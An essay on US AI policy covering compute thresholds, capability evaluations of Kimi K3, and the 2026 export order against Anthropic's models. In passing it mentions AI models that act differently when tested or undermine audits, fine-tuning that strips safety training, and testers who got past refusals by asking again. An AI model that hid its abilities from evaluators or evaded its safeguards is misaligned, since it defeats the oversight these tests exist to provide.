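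The full *Freedman* list applies when officials judge content. In 2002, the Supreme Court required only clear standards and access to a court for Chicago's permits for large gatherings in parks, because the city's decisions did not depend on what people would say there. Testing a model could fall into either category. Officials examine what a model does when they check whether it can break into a network, but they examine the content of its answers when they check whether it will explain how to make a pathogen. A careful legislature would therefore build the stricter safeguards into at least the second kind of test.

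The FRONTIER Act has some of the safeguards *Freedman* calls for, including deadlines and a burden of proof on the Secretary of Commerce. But the developer would have to start the court case, a duty *Freedman* would put on the government. Anthropic's draft bill comes closer to *Freedman* because it requires officials to go to court first.

Officials now act with fewer limits than either bill would set. The Cato Institute's libertarian commentary *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that the administration can penalise an AI company without a specific statute or published reasons, as it did with the June export order. It warns that a future administration could use the same powers against a company it considered "too woke". A court that regarded releasing a model as expressive would find such discretion hard to accept. Even the scholars who defended SB 1047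 in Lawfare said a state would go too far if it rejected developers' safety certificates without reading them, or deliberately set standards that nobody could meet.

A scheme without these safeguards can still last for years. In 2013, the State Department ordered Defense Distributed to take down its gun files under rules that required approval to publish them. In 2016, the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the rules while Defense Distributed's lawsuit continued. The majority gave priority to national security and did not decide whether the files were speech. A dissenting judge objected that officials could refuse a licence almost at will, with no meaningful court review. The government settled the case in 2018.

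A developer would also find it hard to challenge a test result because the government's current tests of hacking ability are classified. Judges can examine secret evidence in private and let lawyers with security clearances see it, but a licensing law would have to provide for this.

### Countries without the American doctrine

Other democracies protect expression without presuming that every licence is unconstitutional. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets countries license broadcasters and cinemas, and it allows other restrictions that are set out in law and necessary in a democratic society. The European Union's charter of rights permits proportionate limits. If the European Commission ordered a developer to withdraw a model, the developer could argue that the order restricted expression more than necessary, but the Commission would not start with the heavy burden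 that an American agency faces.

China requires generative AI services to follow "socialist core values". Paradis describes audits there that examine a model's training data and its answers. To pass, developers remove politically sensitive material from the data. A similar American law would fail under either side's reading of the First Amendment, since Salib and his co-authors agree with Barthold that the government may not decide which political opinions a model can express.

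## How a law can decide which models to control

A law aimed only at the most capable models has to identify them in terms that a developer can apply before release and a court can check afterwards. Lawmakers have tried three criteria: the computation used in training, the money a system costs or earns, and the dangerous things a model can do in a test. They worry about dangerous abilities, but nobody can measure these until the model exists. Developers can estimate training compute and cost much earlier, so most laws use those as substitutes.

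### Estimating training compute

Developers split training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. To process one token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition for each of its parameters. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic. Together that makes about six operations per parameter per token. This gives the estimate that Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommend for most purposes:

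training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives an estimate of 2.7 × 10^25 operations (FLOP) for the training, or 27 followed by 24 zeros. The formula leaves out some arithmetic that grows with the length of the training passages, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 percent less than a detailed calculation.

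Regulators can check the figure against the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the training time, and the share of top speed reached, which is usually between 20 and 60 percent. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. Ten thousand of them running for 90 days at 35 percent of top speed would do 2.7 × 10^25 operations, enough to train the model in the example. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulation because the developer does not have to reveal the model's design or data. They would still require both figures, since a large gap between them could expose a false report.

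The EU uses two training compute thresholds. According to Gomes, the Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. President Biden's revoked order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and so does California's SB 53, as *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes. The example model falls between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so its developer could have safety duties in the EU but none under SB 53.

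The formula assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, but many newer models use only some of them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them divided into 896 groups called experts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model uses only 16 of these experts for any one token. The model card lists 104 billion active parameters, and only those count in the formula. At that size, K3 would have passed 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion training tokens, but would have needed about 160 trillion to pass 10^26. It could therefore be one of the strongest open-weight models in the world and still fall below the American threshold.

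### What the count leaves out

Fine-tuning the example model on one billion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 1/15,000 of the compute used for the original training and far below even the 10^23 threshold. If a law added it to the original total, the total would still round to 2.7 × 10^25. Yet the researchers Gomes cites needed only ten examples to compromise a model's safety training. Under the EU's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant, so a person who removed its safeguards this way would not take on those duties.

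A lower computation threshold for modifications would not solve this, because the amount of computation does not distinguish harmful modifications from harmless ones. A company that teaches a model to answer questions about its insurance policies uses as much computation as someone who teaches it to help with hacking, and often more.

Developers can also raise a model's ability after training by using more computation for each answer. The model may reason at length before it replies, or make many attempts, from which software picks the best. *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it does much more computation when used. A developer who chose the second method would stay below both the EU's systemic-risk threshold and Biden's, because neither counted the computation used to produce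 answers. The user has to pay for that computation with every answer, which limits how many people can use the ability but would not stop a well-funded attacker.

A threshold for single models can miss a dangerous system, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of two models that are dangerous only together. It is also unclear how much computation to count when a developer merges several models into one. If ten models took 10^25 FLOP each, the merged model could count as 10^26 or as 10^25. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, because they expect a merged model to draw mostly on abilities its parts already had. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide computation, and they warn that any definition gives developers an incentive to choose designs that keep the official total low.

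Specialised models can be a concern even when trained with much less compute. ESM3, a biology model, was trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that the Commission can still place such a model in the systemic-risk category by its own decision, if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. SB 53's compute threshold would not cover ESM3.

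All these rules also depend on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime had an independent technical way to check that a reported figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every training run. Outsiders can only estimate. Epoch AI, a research group, identified 33 models released or announced up to mid-2025 that had probably passed 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it could not rule out. Many developers had published too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch inferred the compute of several models from their scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Such estimates are accurate enough to identify a very large model, but not to prove that a model near the threshold has crossed it.

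### Cost and revenue

The AI Kill Switch Act would set its thresholds in dollars instead. As Broadband Breakfast describes the bill, it would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. California's vetoed SB 1047 also had a $100 million cost threshold, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the state.

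Using cloud prices for everyone prevents a developer with cheap chips of its own from claiming a low cost, but the test still differs from a compute threshold. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the 90-day run in the example costs about $43 million, so the model would exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold but not the bill's cost threshold. A real comparison is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimated took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Amodei said cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

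| Trigger | Where it appears | Would it cover the example model? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU guidelines, for general-purpose models | Yes |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, for systemic risk | Yes |
| 10^26 FLOP | Biden's order; SB 53 | No |
| $100 million of computing | SB 1047; AI Kill Switch Act | No, if chips rent for $2 an hour |
| $500 million of revenue in the previous year | AI Kill Switch Act | Only if it sold that well |

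A cost threshold also corresponds to a different amount of computation as prices change. Gomes cites an estimate that AI hardware gets about 30 percent cheaper each year. At that rate, a developer could buy about 1.4 times as much computation for $100 million after one year and nearly three times as much after three, even if the law stayed the same.

The revenue test spares universities, start-ups and anyone who runs a model without selling much, and an official can check it against a company's accounts. But it depends on the previous year's sales, so a new system might have no qualifying revenue during its first months on the market, when its dangers are least familiar. That would depend largely on whether regulators treated it as a new version of an existing product. A developer that gives away its weights may also earn little from them, even if many people use them. Some frontier companies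 do not put selling products first, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives Safe Superintelligence Inc. as an example. A test of research spending, which some supporters of entity-based regulation prefer, would work better for such a company.

### Why fixed lines go out of date

Developers keep training larger models, so a fixed compute threshold covers more of them every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its records above 10^26 FLOP. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment and on how many companies stayed near the frontier. It projected more than 200 by the start of 2030.

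A regulator with few experts cannot examine hundreds of models closely. Erben and colleagues therefore advised the EU to raise its systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, so that officials could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. Dozens more models were likely to cross the existing threshold in the following months.

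By contrast, better data and methods are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach the same ability with less training computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the idea of "effective compute". If a new method halves the computation needed for a given ability, a model that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP is as good as an older one that used 10^25. The law treats the two models differently because it counts only the operations the chips performed.

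Estimates of how fast this happens vary greatly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of about a threefold or fourfold improvement a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests the rate might be sixtyfold, looking only at the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years at the threefold rate, or in about seven months at the sixtyfold rate. Part of the difference may come from followers who learn from a leader's published methods or train on its outputs. A law meant to keep an ability from spreading has to deal with those followers, so the faster figure may be more relevant to such a law.

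Whether to raise or lower a line depends on its purpose. If officials want early warning of new abilities, the line should rise with the largest models. If they want to control every model that has a particular dangerous ability, the line should fall, and the law would soon cover many small developers and older models. Erben and colleagues choose early warning and would deal with the spread of older abilities mainly by other means. That choice suits a government that wants to give software makers and hospitals time to prepare, but it does little to stop an attacker who needs only a leading model from a year ago.

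A legislature could also avoid a fixed threshold. Erben and colleagues discuss setting the threshold automatically at a tenth of the largest known training run. Developers would then find it hard to know in advance whether a planned model would be covered, and a leading company could raise the threshold for everyone by announcing a bigger run. Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent expert body that keeps the threshold under review, with changes that companies can anticipate. Regular reviews would also help, but only if officials act on the results. The EU's law already allows the Commission to change its threshold.

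### Testing what a model can do

Testers can measure dangerous ability directly by giving a model a harmful task in a controlled setting and recording how far it gets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this jointly for Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and shortly before Moonshot planned to release the weights.

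The first part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model must turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Models earn credit for each stage they reach, from crashing the software to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. But K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

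The second part, The Last Ones, was a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps spread over about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with initial access to the network and must do the rest alone. Over ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens each, K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The leading American models, all closed, averaged 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

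A regulator can learn more from these results than from a FLOP count, because they distinguish K3 from frontier models in one kind of danger and show where it falls short. But a statute would need a cut-off. A law that covered any model able to complete the attack would cover K3, which succeeded once in ten attempts, but a law that required success in half the attempts would not. The test result also depends on chance. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, a tester making ten attempts would see no successes about 35 percent of the time. An attacker could keep trying, and at the same success rate would have about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts.

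### What a test can miss

UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary and listed several limits. They used only a small set of tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model. K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than other models' scores. The simulated network had a deliberate route to the end, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, all of which make success easier than it would be in a real company's network.

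The testers had also switched off the closed models' safeguards, which the public versions have, to measure the most those models could do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A law has to specify whether to test models with or without safeguards. For an open-weight model, it is sensible to test without safeguards because users can remove them. For a hosted model, such a test overstates what an ordinary customer can do, but it is the right measure of the danger if someone steals the weights or finds a way around the filters.

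Other errors make a model look weaker than it is. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that its tests probably underestimated GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, slightly because the testers made no special effort to bring out the models' best performance. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers got around this by asking again. Determined users could spend months improving the software around a model or fine-tuning it for hacking. A test result is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum of what a model can do, and a law that treats it as a maximum will exempt some models that become dangerous later. Senator Warner's bill tries to address this by covering models that someone could modify to perform dangerous tasks well, but testers then have to guess which modifications to try.

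Passing a test in one field also gives little assurance about another. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. Tests can lose their value too. By July 2026, four publicly released closed models had completed the test called The Last Ones, and once most new models can complete it, it will no longer separate the leaders from the rest.

A model might also behave differently because it is being tested. A simulated network looks artificial in many ways, and a model that recognised the signs could perform below its ability or act more cautiously than it would in real use. Volkswagen's engineers designed devices to cheat emissions tests, but a model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. In January 2026, almost a year ago, *Frontier AI Auditing* judged that AI systems were at least a few months away from very sophisticated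 planning to undermine an audit. The paper says auditors will eventually need methods that can rule out deception by people or machines.

Companies can also hide things from auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that a developer could disable a safety feature after the test, or train another model without telling the auditor. It therefore recommends rewarding whistleblowers, and accounting for the developer's computing power so that auditors can look for chips whose use is unexplained. Training compute would then help auditors check whether the capability tests covered every model.

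### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds usually treat them as a first filter rather than a measure of danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) describe a regulator using compute to find models that deserve a closer look, and then testing those models. Training compute is easy to calculate, and a developer usually knows it a few weeks before training begins. Capability tests cannot replace this filter, because officials would first have to know which of thousands of models to test.

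*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* defends thresholds in similar terms. It argues that most risks increase gradually and any threshold separates models that are nearly alike, so lawmakers must compromise between the danger they care about and something they can measure. Critics of compute thresholds often accept them for limited purposes. *Beyond Training* calls them useful for identifying potentially capable models during training, but not enough to govern what happens afterwards.

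Regulators of ordinary software never had a measure even as good as a compute threshold. A program's length does not indicate how much harm it can do, since a destructive virus may be much shorter than a harmless word processor. Aviation and medical regulators instead classify programs by their job and by what would happen if they failed, which works because the maker states what the program is for. The closest equivalent to a compute threshold was the limit on key length in the old encryption rules. Key length was a good measure of a cipher's strength but did not indicate whether the user was a bank or a spy, and the limit went out of date within eight years.

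Training compute is a rougher measure than key length, but it applies to a much wider range of abilities. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which those with more training were generally better at predicting text. They say compute helps predict a model's average score over many tasks, but doesn't reliably predict its score on any single one. A law about hacking or biological weapons is concerned with a few particular tasks, so compute is least accurate as a filter for the abilities the law is meant to control. Developers also now do more of the work after the main training stage, which further weakens the link between training compute and ability.

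*The Closing Window* (2026) states two conditions for thresholds to work: advanced models must need large clusters of chips that authorities monitor, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. AISI's results cast doubt on how long any fixed threshold can meet the second condition. The open models AISI tested matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in most of 2025. AISI compared release dates, not training compute, but if the open models also took less compute to train, an ability that one developer reached with a model above the threshold could soon be reached by another with a model below it.

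How much it matters when a threshold catches a harmless model depends on what the law then requires of the developer. The computing for one full run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 for two of Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and about $1 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. The experts who build the tests and interpret the results cost far more, but a developer whose harmless model crossed a low threshold would still lose little if the law required only a short test. If it required yearly audits or a delayed release, the same mistake could ruin a small company, and lawmakers would have good reason to set the threshold higher. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests one way to combine low and high thresholds, with more demanding audits at the higher ones.

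## Whether export law can reach a model

Congress has given no official the power to approve or block a frontier model, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used existing export law to stop two of them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to goods, software and technology. Technology here means information that people need to develop, produce or use another item, such as the drawings for a machine part. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the user.

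Export rules are easiest to apply to a model when someone sends a copy of it abroad. They are harder to apply when the model stays on a server in the United States and only its answers cross the border, which is how most foreign customers use the strongest American models.

### A licence for weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first put model weights on its control list on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The new category, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). In the bureau's numbering, D stands for software and E for technology, so BIS had classed weights as information rather than as a program.

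The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) would have required a developer to get a licence to send such weights to any country, except for companies based in a short list of allied states. Those companies could also have stored the weights outside those states, though not in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, if the building met strict conditions. For example, its main server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.

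The rule also covered weights that a foreign company produced abroad in a facility equipped with chips under US export control. It warned cloud companies that a foreign customer who trained a covered model on their machines would probably export the weights to its home country. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

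Data centre operators approved under the rule could fine-tune a covered model outside the allied states using up to 25 percent of the operations in its original training. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the allowance would be 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or two and a half times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The limit could stop a company from moving most of a training run abroad, but it did not prevent fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards, which takes little compute.

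BIS did not restrict the use of models over the internet or the publication of open weights. The conditions for approved data centres stated that they did not prohibit API access to models, and would do so only if the government placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. A developer of a covered model would have needed a licence to sell one copy to a bank in Brazil, but not to publish the weights for the whole world. The political scientist Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the practical reason for leaving open weights unrestricted is that nobody can contain a model's distribution once its developer has published it.

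In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it held back American innovation. But the government's regulatory agenda listed the repeal as a separate rule, and a year later *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, still described the administration's position as a policy of not enforcing the 2025 rule. Whether or not the rule was formally repealed, no developer ever had to apply for a licence under 4E091.

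### The exclusion for published material

Even without a special exemption, published weights would probably have escaped export controls. Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes software and technology that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, and published encryption code has had much the same treatment since 2000. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, relates the exclusion to First Amendment values of free access to information. The exclusion also makes practical sense, because export licensing cannot keep an item from particular people once everyone can download it.

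It is uncertain whether the exclusion applies in some cases. A few developers of open-weight models attach conditions to their licences, and a condition that limited who could receive the file might take it outside the exclusion. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model before it released the weights. If an American developer did the same, officials could argue that the weights were a controlled item while they were still secret, and order the developer not to release them. The developer would reply that an order against publishing is a prior restraint, and no court has ruled on such a case.

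BIS also narrowed the exclusion in 2020, so it no longer covers files posted on the internet that a 3D printer or similar machine can use directly to make a gun. The US government could try the same approach to control open weights, because people value both kinds of file mainly for what a machine does with them. But the rule would bind only people within reach of American law and would not affect copies already abroad.

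### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The government uses these letters to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without a published rule or public comment. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

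Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under the EAR, anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident is foreign, as are companies incorporated abroad. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining the models. He gave no details of the evidence. The government considered a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards serious enough to help attackers, while Anthropic said the weakness exposed only minor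 flaws that other public models could also find.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows a user's rough location but not their citizenship, so blocking foreign addresses would not have satisfied the order. Within hours the company withdrew both models from everyone, leaving its older models available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people and argued that the same standard, applied to every company, would stop nearly all new releases. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

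Talks began the following Monday. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his statement that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". The exemption also covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the worry is who uses a model, since Mythos 5 had a short list of known users and Fable 5 was open to anyone.

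On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter against the reported technique, though the filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. 9to5Mac reports that the company had also agreed to look for security risks itself, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on protocols for future releases. Anthropic accepted these conditions in private talks while its newest products were off the market, whereas a licensing law would normally set such conditions in public and apply them to every developer.

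OpenAI changed its plans without receiving such a letter. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that the White House asked OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6, and that the company agreed to release the model in stages. Sacks, who had set out the government's case against Anthropic, warned that restricting the most advanced American models would undermine Trump's strategy for winning the AI race.

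### Whether an answer releases the model

The June order was lawful only if using a hosted model counts as an export. Under the EAR, sending or taking an item out of the United States is an export. So is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rules treat it as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer from India who is in Ohio on a temporary visa reads a company's secret design for a controlled machine, the company has exported the design to India.

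A release has to reveal the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. The table applies these ideas to five cases.

| What happens | What the foreign person receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer sends the weights to a company in Brazil | The model | Yes |
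| A developer lets a foreign employee in California work with the weights | The model | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A customer in Canada asks a hosted model a question | An answer | No, under the bureau's earlier opinions on cloud services; yes, under the June order |
| A foreign national in Ohio asks a hosted model a question | An answer | Doubtful, since the answer may not reveal the model; yes, under the June order |
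| A developer posts the weights for anyone to download | The model | Probably outside the EAR, as published material |

Rozenshtein considers weights the easiest part of a model to control because they are "the actual technology item itself". But controlling the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, not a hosted model's ordinary users. Rozenshtein points out that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the weakness and, in the long run, make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad.

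Even that control depends on how the law classifies weights, because the rule on deemed exports covers source code but expressly excludes object code. If weights are technology, as BIS decided in 2025, a foreign employee needs a licence to work with them. If they are closer to object code, as Mark and Scher think, the employee may not need one. Comparing weights to object code would then help a developer under export law, although it weakens the developer's claim to free speech.

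The main obstacle to applying the government's view to ordinary users is how the government has treated cloud services in the past. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that the opinions are still on the bureau's website. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets a reply, without seeing the weights, the architecture or the code. The 2025 rule was also written on the assumption that API access to models would remain open.

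An agency can change its mind, and the opinions concerned software far less capable than Fable 5. A model might explain to a stranger how to break into a bank, which an accounting program on a remote server would not do. But that is a difference in danger, and the test under the EAR is whether something has been released. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange of messages as a release of the model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented extension of laws on technology transfers to the mere use of a model.

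Commerce could answer that access amounts to release because a foreign laboratory could use that access to distil the model. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, distil its models. The lobbyist Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5 and might distil it. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said that nobody had raised the matter with the company.

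The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, though slowly and with difficulty. Yet the EAR let a company give object code to a foreign person in the United States without making a deemed export. By the same reasoning, an answer should not count as a release just because someone could use answers to distill the model.

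Sending object code abroad is still an export, so the comparison helps the foreign national in Ohio more than the customer in Canada, whose case depends on the cloud opinions. Distilling a model also requires asking it many questions, so the risk of distillation would justify a limit on bulk use more easily than a ban on all questions.

### Answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein suggests another theory, under which the export is the model's answer rather than the model. The EAR already control some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If a model told a foreign user how to build such a tool, the answer could be "technology", meaning information needed to develop a controlled item. This avoids the dispute about release, because the user plainly receives the answer.

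The theory fits the government's stated worry but not the order it gave. Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build. Most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with any controlled item. Answers to future questions don't exist yet, so a ban on access to them may be a ban on potential access, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. An answer that only repeats material already in public manuals would have a good claim to the exclusion for published material.

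Under this theory, Commerce could defend a complete ban only by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend on how often the filters fail and what gets through when they do. That is more useful to argue about than the meaning of "release", but a private letter is a poor way to settle it because outsiders could not see the government's evidence. Hoefer also observes that no published standard connects the government's test results to restrictions, although the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models for the leading laboratories.

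### The powers that Lutnick cited

Even if a prompt is an export, Commerce needed grounds to require a licence. Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for finding such a risk. But the order covered all foreign persons, whatever their country or purpose, and the firm knows of no precedent for that. If a Russian agency can easily open an account through a third country, that would support checks on suspicious customers everywhere, but it hardly explains why Anthropic needed a licence for its own Canadian engineers.

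The second provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they read the same section to require. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked what evidence he had and what would lead him to lift the order. Obernolte and Lieu, who later sponsored the two rival emergency bills, signed it.

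Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. He said the order had not gone through a review by other departments and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but "is informed" letters follow a different process. He also said that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from a company, and that another part of the Commerce Department was responsible for assessing models. This may be enough for section 744.22, which provides for such letters, but it doesn't show that the department could skip the steps in the 2018 act if it also relied on that act.

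The International Emergency Economic Powers Act might have covered cloud access more directly. The Treasury Department uses it to run economic sanctions, and its sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud services. But Congress amended the act to protect "informational materials", a term that arguably includes a model's answers, and the Treasury has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that no single set of rules clearly supports what Commerce did.

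Mayer Brown describes a more orderly approach. The EAR have a holding category, 0Y521, for items that BIS has not yet placed elsewhere on its list. Under it, BIS could publish the capabilities that concern it and control every model that has them, so developers would know the limit before releasing a model. That would address the complaint about secret letters to single companies, but it would not settle whether using a model is an export.

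### No ruling, and a stalled bill

The courts had a chance to decide that question. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion, which makes litigation software, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use the model. Legion argued that the order went beyond the export statutes and that the protection for informational materials covered the model.

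Legion brought the case, although Anthropic had the most to lose. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had withdrawn its claims after the government lifted the order. An order that lasts 18 days is hard to test in court because the dispute is likely to end before a judge reaches the main question. No judge ruled on Legion's claims, so the order is a precedent only in practice. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path in Trump's June executive order.

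Congress had been working on the gap before the order. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that the 2018 act lets Commerce control. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill defines remote access as access to an item by a foreign person, over a network from a different location, that poses a serious risk to national security. That definition might cover both the customer in Canada and the foreign national in Ohio whose question goes to a server in Virginia.

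The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate sent it to its Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced their own version in December. The bill was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote on 30 June, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027 if the Senate does not pass it.

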